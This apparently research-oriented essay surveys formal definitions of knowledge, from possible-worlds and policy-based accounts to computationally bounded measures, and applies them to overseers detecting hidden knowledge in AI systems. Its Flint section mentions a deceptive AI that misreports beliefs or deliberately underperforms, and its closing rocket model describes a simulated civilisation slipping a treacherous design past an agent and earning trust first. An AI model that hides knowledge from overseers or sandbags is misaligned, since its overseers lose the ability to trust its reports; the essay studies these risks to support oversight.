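An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) uses this idea to support a general link between knowledge and action, the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. If a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, then the agent must know that the condition holds in order to perform it. For example, if a cash machine never pays out more than an account's balance, it must know that the balance is large enough when it pays.

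If what the machine does depends only on its internal state, then whenever it pays out £50, it would also do so in every possible situation in which it had the same state. Since it never overpays, the account contains at least £50 in all of those situations, which is what it means here for the machine to know that the account does.

This principle does not apply to lucky guesses, because a machine that pays at random will sometimes overpay. It also does not apply to most reasons for choosing a plan. The importer can use the northern port whether or not the southern one is on strike, so the southern strike isn't a condition for using the northern port.

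In *Knowledge is Freedom*, the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant defines knowledge by what an agent could do. Let $E$ be the set of environments the agent might be in and $A$ the set of actions it might take. A policy is a function that assigns an action in $A$ to each environment in $E$, and $P$ is the set of policies the agent could carry out. A fact is a function $\varphi$ from environments to answers. For instance, $\varphi$ might give "strike" in some environments and "no strike" in the others.

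Suppose we pick a policy $c(f)$ from $P$ for each answer $f$. We can combine these into a conditional policy, which uses whichever of them matches the true answer:

$$p_c(e)=c(\varphi(e))(e).$$

The agent knows the fact if every conditional policy formed in this way is also in $P$, meaning that $P$ is closed under conditionals on the fact.

Suppose the importer faces only two environments, a strike at the southern port or no strike, and has only two actions, shipping north or shipping south. There are then four policies.

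| Policy | If there is a strike | If there is no strike | Available without the knowledge | Available with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the northern port | North | North | Yes | Yes |
| Always use the southern port | South | South | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid the strike | North | South | No | Yes |
| Ship into the strike | South | North | No | Yes |

A firm that can't tell whether there will be a strike can carry out only "always north" and "always south". Following "always north" if there is a strike and "always south" if there isn't amounts to avoiding the strike, which the firm can't do. So the firm does not know about the strike. A firm that can carry out all four policies does know, because combining any of them in this way gives one of the same four.

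Because Garrabrant's definition requires that the firm be able to ship into the strike, odd as that may seem, a fact can guide what an agent does without the agent knowing it. Suppose the firm owns software that diverts ships from any port on strike. The staff can override the software and send every ship to one port, but they have no other way to learn about strikes and cannot make the software send ships to the port on strike. They can then carry out the first three policies but not the fourth, so by this definition the firm doesn't know about the strike, even though strikes determine where its ships go.

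The definition can also count an agent as knowing a fact it cannot state. Suppose the adviser recommends the northern port if and only if there will be a strike. The director can follow his advice or do the opposite, which gives her all four policies. By this definition she knows about the strike, though she may never have heard of the dockers. The Knowledge of Preconditions principle gives a similar result, because she could receive that recommendation only if a strike was coming.

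This conclusion depends on there being only two environments. Suppose the southern port might flood instead, and the adviser would recommend the northern port in that case too. The director can no longer distinguish a strike from a flood. She knows only that one or the other will happen, which Garrabrant calls a coarser fact, so she can't plan to call a mediator if there is a strike and an insurer if there is a flood. If the adviser would also recommend the northern port whenever his brother-in-law had an empty warehouse there, she would know even less.

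Garrabrant points out some odd consequences of his definition. An agent cannot know its own action. If the director knew which port she was going to choose, she would have to be able to follow the policy of choosing the port she does not choose, which is impossible. An agent with only one possible action knows everything, because every conditional policy it could form amounts to taking that action. A commenter on the post suggests also requiring the agent to have policies that distinguish the possible answers, so that it could demonstrate its knowledge.

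A more serious difficulty is saying which policies an agent "could" carry out, and Garrabrant says he is confused about this himself. A comment on the post suggests treating the environments as the agent's own beliefs about what might be the case, and saying that something "could" happen if an underlying proof process cannot rule it out. This would at least leave room for knowledge of logical facts, since someone who hasn't tried dividing 113,327 can still have two environments in mind.

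### Should one act only on what one knows?

Being able to act on a fact does not make it reasonable to do so. In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley (2008) argue that one should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if one knows it. They point to how people criticise one another. In one example, Hannah and Sarah are looking for a restaurant, and Hannah follows a hunch down the wrong street. Sarah could naturally tell her that she shouldn't have gone that way, because she did not know that the restaurant was there.

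Lotteries provide another argument. Suppose someone has one of 10,000 tickets for a prize of \$5,000, and a friend offers her a cent for it. She reasons that the ticket will lose, and that a cent is better than nothing, so she sells. This is clearly a mistake, since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. The principle explains the mistake, because she didn't know that the ticket would lose, however likely she thought it was.

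Hawthorne and Stanley also hold that when a choice depends on a proposition, knowing the proposition is enough to permit treating it as a reason. A choice depends on a proposition, in their sense, if the best option given that the proposition is true differs from the best option given that it is false.

Jessica Brown (2008) offers a counterexample to this second claim. A surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove his diseased left kidney that afternoon. Before operating, she checks his records. A student asks whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she does, but she shouldn't operate without checking, because removing the wrong kidney would be terrible. If the nurse is right, the surgeon knows that the left kidney is diseased but may not yet act on it.

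One reply, which Stanley has defended at length, is that whether a person knows something depends partly on how much is at stake for her. This implies that the surgeon may have known over lunch which kidney it was and stopped knowing when she picked up the scalpel, though her evidence hadn't changed. Another reply, which Timothy Williamson suggests, is that she knows which kidney it is but may not know that she knows, and that more serious decisions require this further knowledge. Both replies preserve the principle, but neither fits the nurse's remark very naturally.

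In *Acting on Knowledge* (2010), Jennifer Lackey raises a different problem for the claim that knowing a fact is enough to act on it. A specialist might know a patient's diagnosis only because a reliable trainee told her what it was. She has not seen the test results or heard the trainee's reasons, and Lackey thinks she should not act on the diagnosis until she has learned more. Similarly, even if the importer's director can know from the adviser that the northern port is better, she may be wrong to sign without asking why.

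Other critics argue that knowledge isn't necessary. Suppose a traveller looks at a station clock that reads 2.10 and runs to catch the 2.15 train. It really is 2.10, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Most philosophers would say she does not know the time, because her belief is true only by luck. But it seems reasonable for her to run. Ram Neta has proposed that a person can act on something if she is justified in believing that she knows it.

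Defenders of the knowledge principle can reply that the traveller did something she shouldn't have, but had a good excuse. This seems strained, because people usually need excuses for mistakes, and it is hard to say what she should have done differently at the time. She could have checked another clock, but many people would miss their trains if they always had to do that first.

The main alternative is to act on probabilities. Suppose that using the northern port costs the importer \$5,000 more, and that a strike would cost it \$40,000 if it used the southern one. It should use the northern port if the probability of a strike is above $5{,}000/40{,}000$, or 12.5%. If the probability is 15%, the importer should ship north even though it can't claim to know that there will be a strike. Probabilities also explain the surgeon's caution. If she is 99.99% sure which kidney to remove, and a mistake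 would be as bad as wasting a million minutes, then operating without checking the records has an expected loss equivalent to 100 minutes, while checking them takes only one minute.

The probabilities must be well founded, or Hannah could defend her hunch by saying she had been 90% sure. It is hard to say what this requires. Hawthorne and Stanley can accept that the importer should act on a 15% chance of a strike, as long as it knows the chance is 15%. But people rarely know exactly how probable their evidence makes something, and they still have to decide. Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), argues that a probabilistic belief can itself be knowledge, even if the person has no further belief about the probability. If she is right, the two views may be more similar than they seem. In the cases above, probabilities seem to explain more, without implying that the surgeon knows at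 some times and not at others.

The outcome of this debate has limited bearing on hidden knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley's principle is about what an agent should do, so an agent can still act on something it doesn't know. The principle also covers only the propositions that the agent itself treats as reasons. The director's reason for using the northern port was that her adviser recommended it, which she knew. She can follow the principle without knowing anything about the dockers, whose contract was the adviser's reason for recommending the port.

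### The work needed to use what one knows

Most of these accounts put no limit on how much computation an agent needs to use its knowledge. Moore acknowledges that his account implies logical omniscience, so that anyone who knows the laws of arithmetic also knows that every positive integer is the sum of four squares. He also notes, crediting McCarthy, that his theory can't distinguish someone who can check whether a given number solves a complicated equation from someone who can find a solution.

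Suppose someone finds a note on the safe's door that gives a 600-digit number and says that the combination is its two prime factors, smaller first. The number has only one such pair of factors, so the same combination opens the safe in every world compatible with what she knows. She therefore counts as able to open the safe under Moore's definition. But she may have no way of finding the factors, although she could check a suggested pair by multiplying them. Moore wanted the agent to have a description of the action that she could follow, and he identified this with having a name that refers to the same action in every possible world. This works for empirical facts, because "the combination of this safe" could have referred to other numbers, but it fails for logical facts, because "the smaller prime factor of this number" refers to the same number in every possible world, whether or not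 anyone can work it out.

The Knowledge of Preconditions principle has the same limitation if knowledge means only that a fact holds in every situation compatible with the agent's internal state. With only the adviser's encrypted appendix, the importer would count as knowing when the dockers' contract ran out, as long as any other date would have produced different encrypted text.

Garrabrant begins to account for limits on an agent's time to think. Suppose that a question has four possible answers, numbered 1 to 4, and that an agent has time to work out either whether the number is odd or whether it is greater than 2, but not both. With two actions to choose from, there are 16 policies. An agent that knew only whether the number was odd could carry out four of them. The agent that can choose what to work out can carry out six, but it cannot, for example, take one action if the number is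 3 and the other action otherwise. That policy amounts to following one policy if the number is odd and another if it is even, and the agent can carry out each of those two policies on its own. So by Garrabrant's definition the agent doesn't fully know whether the number is odd, although it has time to find out and can carry out more policies than an agent that does know.

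## What counts as knowing a fact in a computationally simple form?

Low-complexity knowledge is whatever a short, fast readout can recover from an agent's state. Taken literally, this implies that a brick knows every theorem in mathematics, so the definition needs revision. We can start with a simpler definition that ignores computation and add conditions as needed.

### Information in the agent's state

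Perhaps an agent knows a fact if its state carries information about that fact. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures this with *mutual information*. If $S$ is the agent's state and $Y$ is the answer to some question, their mutual information is

$$I(S;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid S).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y\mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen $S$. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

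Suppose a clerk picks two different two-digit primes at random and stores only their product in a computer. There are 21 two-digit primes, which make 210 pairs, so her choice has $\log_2 210$, or about 7.7, bits of uncertainty. Every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the product determines the pair, and the mutual information between the product and the pair is the full 7.7 bits. If the computer stores 8,633, for instance, she must have picked 89 and 97. But the computer stores neither prime, so anyone who wants them has to factor 8,633. Dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, would reach 89 on the 24th try.

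Twenty-four divisions take almost no time, but with larger primes the factors can be impractical to recover. Suppose the clerk picks two primes of 1,024 bits each. Their product has about 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, and it still determines the factors completely, so the computer knows them by the mutual information definition. Yet no publicly known method could recover them in a practical amount of time on existing computers, and the RSA encryption system relies on this.

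In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) rejects mutual information for a broader reason. Light that bounces off people and strikes a rock changes the state of the rock's electrons, so the rock's state carries information about human affairs. Nearly every region of space has high mutual information with the rest of the world in this way, and it would be odd to say that all these regions are gaining knowledge.

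Flint wants to find out what an AI system knows by looking at its internals, because a deceptive system might misreport its beliefs or lose bets on purpose to seem less intelligent than it is. If he discovered that his robot vacuum cleaner had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, he might switch it off. He would be less concerned if it had only recorded videos of people, even if they contained all the data needed to reach that understanding. So he is looking for information that the system is also ready to act on, and mutual information doesn't distinguish these two cases.

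A commenter on Flint's post accepts that the rock knows about human affairs, since someone could learn about those affairs by examining its electrons for long enough. This use of "know" is possible, but it would not help an overseer, because a system would then know almost everything. The commenter also gives a more useful example, a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes. A hash is a scrambled summary that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Someone could check a guess about what the computer had seen by hashing the guess, but could not read the observations directly from the record.

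Another commenter suggests measuring knowledge by program length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x\mid r)$ is the length of the shortest program that does so when given $r$. The knowledge about $x$ in a region with state $r$ would then be $K(x)-K(x\mid r)$. The commenter soon withdrew the proposal because it ignores running time. Given the 2,048-bit number, a short program that tries every possible divisor will eventually output its factors, so $K(x\mid r)$ is tiny, and the proposal gives the same wrong answer as mutual information.

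### A short and fast program

The obvious fix is to limit the computation, so that an agent knows a fact if some program of at most $k$ bits outputs the fact within $t$ steps when given the agent's state. With sensible limits, a computer that stores both 1,024-bit primes knows the factors, because a short program can copy them out, while a computer that stores only the product does not know them.

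The table shows why the definition needs both limits. It compares three programs that print the smaller factor, with rough sizes chosen for illustration.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length plus $\log_2$ of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the factor from the state, if it is there | 100 | $2^{10}$ | 110 |
| Print a factor written into the program | 1,124 | $2^{10}$ | 1,134 |
| Try every possible divisor of the product | 300 | $2^{1044}$ | 1,344 |

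The last column is a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed to combine the two costs. For a fact $x$ and a state $s$, it is

$$Kt(x\mid s)=\min_p\big(|p|+\log_2 T(p,s)\big),$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that output $x$ from $s$, $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits, and $T(p,s)$ is the number of steps it takes. The logarithm makes one extra bit of program cost as much as a doubling of the running time. This is a natural exchange rate, because a program can leave out $n$ bits of a stored answer and search for them instead, which makes it $n$ bits shorter but takes up to $2^n$ times as many steps.

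Levin's measure is convenient for comparing programs, but an overseer is better off with separate limits on program length and running time. A total of 150 could come from a 140-bit program that runs for about a thousand steps, or from a 50-bit program that runs for $2^{100}$ steps, which no existing computer could finish.

### The program that always says "yes"

The definition fails for questions with short answers. Hardly any program is shorter or faster than one that ignores its input and prints "yes", and that program correctly answers "Is this theorem true?" for Fermat's Last Theorem and every other theorem. It gives the same answers when its input is the state of a brick, so the definition implies that the brick knows every theorem.

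Limiting the program's length does not help with yes-or-no questions. A program that prints a 1,024-bit factor has to contain the factor or find it, but a yes-or-no answer is a single bit, so any limit that allows useful programs also allows one that just prints the answer. Levin's measure has the same problem, since it assigns every yes-or-no fact a very low complexity whatever the agent's state.

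Halpern, Moses and Vardi discuss a version of this objection in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994). Given a yes-or-no question, an agent can run a program that always outputs "yes" and one that always outputs "no", and one of them must be right. But they would not say that the agent therefore has a way of answering the question, because it may not know which program to use.

### A family of cases

The natural response is to require that the program work in other cases too. Let a family $F$ be a set of pairs $(s,y)$, where $s$ is a state the agent might be in and $y$ is the right answer in that case. The family has to include the agent's actual state. An agent then has low-complexity knowledge of the answer, relative to $F$, $k$ and $t$, if a single program $r$ of at most $k$ bits gives

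$$r(s)=y\quad\text{for every }(s,y)\in F,$$

taking at most $t$ steps each time. In practice, one would allow it a small proportion of errors.

Suppose the importer's adviser has written a report every spring for many years, and the question each year is whether the dockers' contract will lapse that autumn. A readout that always outputs "yes" is wrong in the years when the contract didn't lapse. A readout that finds the contract's end date in each report and checks whether it falls in the autumn can be right every year. If the adviser encrypts his reports and keeps the key, no short, fast readout will be right every year.

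The family also has to be large, or a program could pass by listing the answers. Suppose there are $n$ cases and coin tosses decide the answers, so the states carry no information about them. Any given program gets all $n$ right with probability $2^{-n}$. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ programs of at most $k$ bits, so the chance that any of them gets every case right is less than $2^{k+1-n}$. If $k$ is 1,000 and there are 1,100 cases, this chance is less than $2^{-99}$. With only 900 cases, a 1,000-bit program could have room for a complete list.

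*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) describes a case that shows what the definition includes. Alice has a number $n$ in her memory, and the question is whether $n$ is prime. A test that Michael Rabin published in 1980 picks a random number $a$ below $n$ and does a quick calculation with $a$ and $n$. The test never flags a prime $n$ as composite, and it flags a composite $n$ for at least half of the possible choices of $a$. A composite number therefore has at most a one in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 independent tries.

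This test is short and fast even for 2,048-bit numbers. So a computer that stores the product of two large primes has low-complexity knowledge that the number is composite, even if nobody has ever run the test on it, although it has no such knowledge of the factors. This is the right result for an overseer, who could run the test herself, though some people will find it strange to call this knowledge. Counting it as knowledge makes the simple-knowledge claim easier to satisfy, because an agent then counts as knowing whatever anyone could quickly work out from its state.

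### Christiano's test

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a computation. His informal test of reasonableness is that the ascription must not itself do the "hard work". He uses examples to explain what this means, and says that it is the largest source of informality in his definition.

An ascription fails the test if, for example, someone runs a strong chess program on a position and then says that a brick believes Black will win. The prediction may well be accurate, but only because of the chess program. If such ascriptions counted as reasonable, an ascription-universal question-answerer would have to play chess as well as the best chess program to match the beliefs ascribed to a brick.

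The definition with a family is meant to make his test precise. The time limit restricts how much work the readout can do when it runs, and the length limit restricts how much work its designer can do in advance and store in it. The family rules out answers that happen to be right but don't depend on the agent's state.

If the time limit is generous, a chess program could still qualify as a readout. One can guard against this by running a second readout on the same question, under the same limits, but without the agent's state. If the second readout does equally well, the state contributed nothing. The chess program passes only if it does better with the brick than without it. In the example of the adviser's reports, the readout clearly needs the reports.

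The limit $k$ on the length of the program that extracts a fact is a matter of choice. Christiano imagines an atom-by-atom simulation of a room with two people in it. The simulation contains a great deal of information about the people, but in terms of atoms, and he assumes that some reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about the people to the simulation. Suppose the shortest fast program that can tell from the atoms whether one of the people is smiling is ten million bits long. Then the simulation has low-complexity knowledge of the smile if $k$ is ten million but not if $k$ is one million, and there may be no deeper fact about whether it "really" knows.

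### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Moses and Vardi's aim was to model agents that act on what they can compute, so they treat an agent's method of answering questions as part of the agent. They divide its local state into an algorithm $A$ and the remaining data $\ell$. When it gets a statement $\varphi$ and the data, the algorithm has to stop and return "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent doesn't know that $\varphi$ is true, rather than that $\varphi$ is false, and "?" means that the algorithm can't tell. The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of $\varphi$, which they write as $X\varphi$, according to the rule

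$$X\varphi\iff A(\varphi,\ell)=\text{“Yes”}.$$

They contrast this with *implicit knowledge*, $K\varphi$, the possible-worlds kind, which does not account for the work of reasoning. With only the encrypted appendix, the importer would have implicit but not algorithmic knowledge of when the dockers' contract ran out.

An expert at blackjack can know more than a novice in two ways. She may have more data, because she remembers the cards from earlier rounds, and she may have a better algorithm for deciding whether to draw another card. The distinction between data and algorithm isn't always clear. For example, Halpern and colleagues note that one can treat an encryption key either as data or as part of the decryption algorithm.

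The rule by itself allows an algorithm that always returns "Yes", so they acknowledge that it defines a kind of belief. For knowledge, they also require the algorithm to be *sound*. Whenever the agent uses the algorithm, in any situation and about any statement, "Yes" must imply that the agent implicitly knows the statement and "No" must imply that it doesn't. An algorithm that always returns "Yes" is not sound, because it will eventually be asked about a false statement. But an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound, so they also define completeness. An algorithm is *complete* for a given set of statements and a given set of data if it always returns "Yes" or "No" on them. Together, the two sets serve much the same purpose as the family of cases.

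The main difference from low-complexity knowledge is that the algorithm belongs to the agent, whereas an overseer can supply her own readout. The definition doesn't limit the algorithm's length or running time, although according to the paper, it should finish within one round of the agent's activity. An agent with a key in its memory might therefore know something that an overseer could not easily find, because she would need to know where the key was and how to use it. Specifying the location need not add much to the length of her readout, since 40 bits are enough to pick out one of a trillion places in memory, but she would still have to discover which 40 bits to use.

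The paper also gives an example of an agent that has information but doesn't use it. A computer keeps sending a message until it receives an acknowledgement from the recipient. A third computer then sends it something that could not have been sent unless the message had arrived. The first computer now has enough information in its state to infer that it can stop, but it normally continues because its program checks only for the acknowledgement.

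### Awareness

Another way to avoid logical omniscience is to list what an agent can have beliefs about. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, propose a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In their later version, each possible world $w$ has a set $\mathcal{A}(w)$ of statements that the agent is aware of there. The agent explicitly knows $\varphi$ at $w$ if it implicitly knows $\varphi$ and is aware of it:

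$$X\varphi\iff K\varphi\ \wedge\ \varphi\in\mathcal{A}(w).$$

This suits someone who has never thought of a possibility. The importer's director might have had no idea that the dockers had a contract that could lapse, in which case she could neither know nor doubt that it had lapsed. It is less natural when the question is about the factors of a large number. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2007), return to Alice, who can't tell whether a number is prime. A modeller who knows that the number is prime can say that Alice is "not aware" that it is. But Alice has thought of the possibility and can't work out the answer.

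The larger problem is that the logic doesn't determine what goes into the set $\mathcal{A}(w)$. Halpern and Pucella point out that anyone who uses an awareness model has to explain where it comes from. Without an explanation, a modeller could put every theorem in a brick's awareness set, and the brick would again know them all.

Algorithmic knowledge provides one explanation of awareness, in which an agent is aware of a statement when its algorithm answers "Yes" or "No" about it. If the algorithm is sound, algorithmic knowledge is then implicit knowledge plus awareness. In other cases it may be better to leave the algorithm out. If Alice worries that an eavesdropper has read her message, she may not know or care what method the eavesdropper would use. An awareness model lets her assign a probability to the message having been read without specifying how.

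### Usable information

The definition with a family gives only a yes-or-no verdict. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead measure how much information an observer with limited abilities can use. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods available to the observer. Each method $f$ takes either a state $x$ or nothing, written $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every possible answer. If $f[x](y)$ is the probability it gives to the answer $y$ after seeing $x$, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve:

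$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big].$$

The observer's uncertainty without the state, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)$, is the same quantity for methods that receive nothing. The *$\mathcal{V}$-information* from $X$ to $Y$ is the reduction in uncertainty,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

Xu and colleagues require that the observer always be free to ignore the state, so seeing it can't make the best prediction worse. $\mathcal{V}$-information is therefore never negative. It equals ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method.

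Subtracting what the observer could predict without the state ensures that a program that always gives the same answer gets no credit. About one in 11.6 whole numbers near 113,327 is prime, so a program that calls them all composite is right 91% of the time. But an observer who knows only how common primes are has about 0.42 bits of uncertainty about whether such a number is prime, and the program does not reduce that uncertainty. A readout that always correctly determined from the number whether it was prime would provide the full 0.42 bits.

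Calculation can increase the $\mathcal{V}$-information a state has about something else, but it can't increase the mutual information between them. For example, if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only ordinary methods of reading text, an encrypted message has almost no $\mathcal{V}$-information about its subject, but the decrypted message may have a lot. Xu and colleagues therefore say that computation can create usable information.

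$\mathcal{V}$-information also depends on direction. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all reasonably fast programs, two primes provide complete usable information about their product, but as far as anyone knows, the product provides far less about the primes. For example, if no method in $\mathcal{V}$ can use the product to guess a middle binary digit of the smaller prime better than a coin toss, the product provides one bit of mutual information about that digit but no usable information.

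In practice, an observer must estimate $\mathcal{V}$-information from a sample of cases, and Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error. The limit is higher for more complicated sets of methods because they can fit a sample by coincidence, much as a long program can pass a test by listing the answers. For most such sets, the limit falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so four times as many cases would halve it.

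This makes the measure suitable for studying what a neural network's internal state represents. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a state may have high mutual information with an answer but little usable information about it, because the state encodes the answer in a complicated form. The paper also defines how much usable information a state has beyond some other variable. If that variable is everything the system has reported, this quantity is close to a measure of hidden knowledge. Researchers look for this kind of information when they train small readouts, called probes, on the states of language models.

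### Facts that could not have been otherwise

Whether the dockers' contract lapses varies from year to year, so it is easy to find a family of cases with different answers. This is much harder for a single logical fact, such as whether 113,327 is prime. The right answer is the same in every possible case, so a program that always says "yes" is always right. Without the requirement for a family with different answers, even an object that computes nothing would count as knowing that 113,327 is prime.

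$\mathcal{V}$-information gives the opposite result. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes a method that always assigns probability 1 to the number being prime, there is no uncertainty for the state to reduce. So no state provides usable information about the fact, not even the state of a mathematician who has just finished the 67 divisions.

Halpern and Pucella avoid this in Alice's case by letting "prime" refer to whatever number she has in her memory. The family then includes composite numbers. But someone has to decide which numbers belong in it, and the choice matters. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of $\mathcal{V}$-information for single cases, which is

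$$\log_2 f[x](y)-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y),$$

where $f$ is the best method with the state and $g$ is the best without it. It can be negative, if the method that sees the state does worse in that case. Suppose that a readout is certain, correctly, that 113,327 is prime. If the family is all numbers of about that size, the readout provides 3.5 bits. If it is only those that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide, nearly a third of them are prime, and the same readout provides 1.6 bits. So even a measure for single cases depends on the other cases.

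For Fermat's Last Theorem, there is no obvious number to vary. Requiring a readout to be right about all statements of arithmetic up to some length would be too strict, because many people know that the theorem is true and none of them could come close to meeting that standard. A more promising family is the other questions the agent answers in the same way. Suppose a mathematician keeps a notebook of statements and puts a tick or a cross next to each one she settles. A readout that finds a statement and reports the mark next to it is short and fast. If it is right about every entry, including the false statements, it seems fair to say that the notebook contains low-complexity knowledge of the theorem.

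This works because we can see what the marks are for. A trained network does not come with a list of the questions that a given mechanism answers, so an overseer has to work out the list before she can test a readout on it. An answer may also have no mechanism behind it. Christiano compares a computation that works out a result with one that has the same result written into it, and says one might trust the first but regard the second as a wild guess. If a plan relies on a fact stored as a single "yes", the overseer can easily copy out the "yes", but there may be no other cases that show what question it answers.

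## What happens when only a part of the agent knows the fact?

A readout can search the whole of an agent's state, but the part of the agent that chooses its plans usually sees only some of it. The importer's director, for instance, could not look inside her adviser's head. An agent could know less than its adviser even when the adviser is a program running on the agent's own computer, where the agent carries out every step of the adviser's reasoning itself. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Taylor uses a small mathematical model to examine how this could happen.

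### The rocket model

The agent in Taylor's model can think for itself about how to reach Neptune, or it can ask the alien civilisation it simulates for a rocket design. The civilisation may have good reason to supply one that works, since a working rocket is useful for many goals. But the design could also be treacherous. For example, the rocket might carry robots programmed to pursue the civilisation's values.

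Taylor turns this story into a puzzle about strings of binary digits. Let $h$ be a hash function whose outputs look random. A design $z$ succeeds if $h(z)$ begins with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the first digit of $z$ itself is 1. The civilisation knows one successful design that is clean, $c$, and one that is treacherous, $t$. At first, the agent knows neither.

The agent cares more about getting a working rocket than about avoiding treachery. As an illustration, suppose that success is worth 10 to it and that treachery in a working rocket costs it 1. If $S(z)$ is 1 for a successful design and 0 for any other, and $T(z)$ is the first digit of $z$, the agent's utility is

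$$U(z)=S(z)\,\big(10-T(z)\big).$$

So $c$ is worth 10, $t$ is worth 9, and a design that fails is worth nothing.

The agent has almost no chance of finding a successful design by itself. Each design it tries has one chance in $2^{100}$ of working, so it would need about $1.27\times10^{30}$ tries on average. A computer that tried $10^{18}$ designs a second would take about 40,000 years. Checking a design that someone else has found takes one hash.

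The civilisation sends $t$. The agent hashes it, finds the 100 zeros, and builds the rocket, because 9 is better than nothing.

Taylor assumes that both sides follow causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects. Once the agent has received $t$, refusing it would only leave the agent without a rocket. An agent that could commit in advance to rejecting every design that begins with 1 might do better. If the civilisation knew about this commitment and preferred a clean rocket to none, it would send $c$.

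### What the agent knows at launch

The agent can check both of the properties that matter, so its plan does not rely on hidden knowledge. It can compute one hash to see that $t$ works and read the first digit to see that $t$ is treacherous. The choice of $t$ depended on both facts, since the agent would have rejected a design that failed and the civilisation would not have picked $t$ if it had been clean. The program that checks these properties is short and fast, and it gives the right answer for any other design too. So the agent has low-complexity knowledge of the facts its plan depends on, as the simple-knowledge claim requires.

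The agent lacks the clean alternative, and having $t$ doesn't help it find one. It could change the first digit of $t$ from 1 to 0, but the new string would have an unrelated hash and only one chance in $1.27\times10^{30}$ of working. The plan does not depend on $c$, because the civilisation would have sent $t$ even if it had never found $c$. The agent loses 1 the way a shopper loses money when she knows exactly what she is buying but doesn't know that the shop next door sells it for less.

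Still, the civilisation is a simulation, so $c$ may be stored in the agent's own memory. Suppose that the simulation takes up a terabyte, or $8\times10^{12}$ bits, and that every design is 1,000 bits long. The agent could hash the 1,000 bits that start at each position and keep any string that begins with 0 and passes the test. This would take eight trillion hashes, far fewer than $1.27\times10^{30}$. If the civilisation has stored $c$ in plain form, the agent will find it and get its full 10. If the civilisation stores its designs in encoded form, the search will fail and the agent will again have to choose between $t$ and nothing.

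The model stipulates that the civilisation knows $c$ and $t$, but it leaves out that the agent's computer has to compute whatever the civilisation computes. If the aliens had found their designs by trial and error, the agent's computer would already have computed about $10^{30}$ hashes, and the agent could have run the same search without them and kept the clean design. Simulating them makes sense only if they have found a better method, such as a weakness in the hash function, that the agent would not have found with as little computation.

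Taylor thinks this is a strange position because the agent gets better rockets by thinking about someone who thinks about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly. But she suggests that humans might end up in the same position. If we had powerful enough computers, the easiest way to solve hard mathematical problems might be to create an artificial general intelligence that didn't share our goals and have it solve them.

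### When treachery is hard to check

The agent's position is much worse if it cannot tell which designs are treacherous. Suppose we change the model so that every design includes the product of two 1,024-bit primes, and a design is treacherous if a particular middle digit of the smaller prime is 1. The civilisation multiplied the primes together, so it knows that digit for each of its designs. To find the digit, the agent would have to factor the product, which is impractical for numbers of this size.

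The agent can still confirm that $t$ works, but $t$ now looks just like a clean design. The civilisation chose $t$ because of a fact about its smaller prime, and if that fact had been different, the agent would have built another rocket. The agent's plan therefore depends on hidden knowledge, a fact that the part making the decision doesn't know.

An agent that understood the civilisation's goals could work out that the design was probably treacherous, just as someone can infer a remote digit of π from a trusted adviser's recommendation. So the knowledge stays hidden only if the agent is unsure what the civilisation wants. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the civilisation is hostile and would send a treacherous design, and a 95% chance that it is friendly and would send a clean one. The expected value of building the rocket is then $0.95\times10+0.05\times9=9.95$. The agent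 should build it, and the most it can lose through treachery is 1.

But the loss from treachery is not guaranteed to be so small. If it is 100, a treacherous rocket is worth −90, and the agent's choice depends on whether it can check for treachery.

| | Treachery costs 1 | Treachery costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can check for treachery | It builds a treacherous rocket and gets 9 | It rejects a treacherous design and gets 0 |
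| The agent cannot check, and thinks the chance of treachery is 5% | It builds the rocket, expecting 9.95 | It builds the rocket, expecting 5, and gets −90 if the design is treacherous |

With the larger loss, being able to check would raise the agent's expected payoff from 5 to $0.95\times10=9.5$, so the check would be worth 4.5. An agent that can check never has to accept a design that leaves it worse off than having no rocket, but one that can't has to rely on its estimate of the civilisation's motives, and should refuse any design if it thinks the chance of treachery is above 10%. A hostile civilisation would therefore want to seem friendly, which it could do by sending clean designs for smaller projects first.

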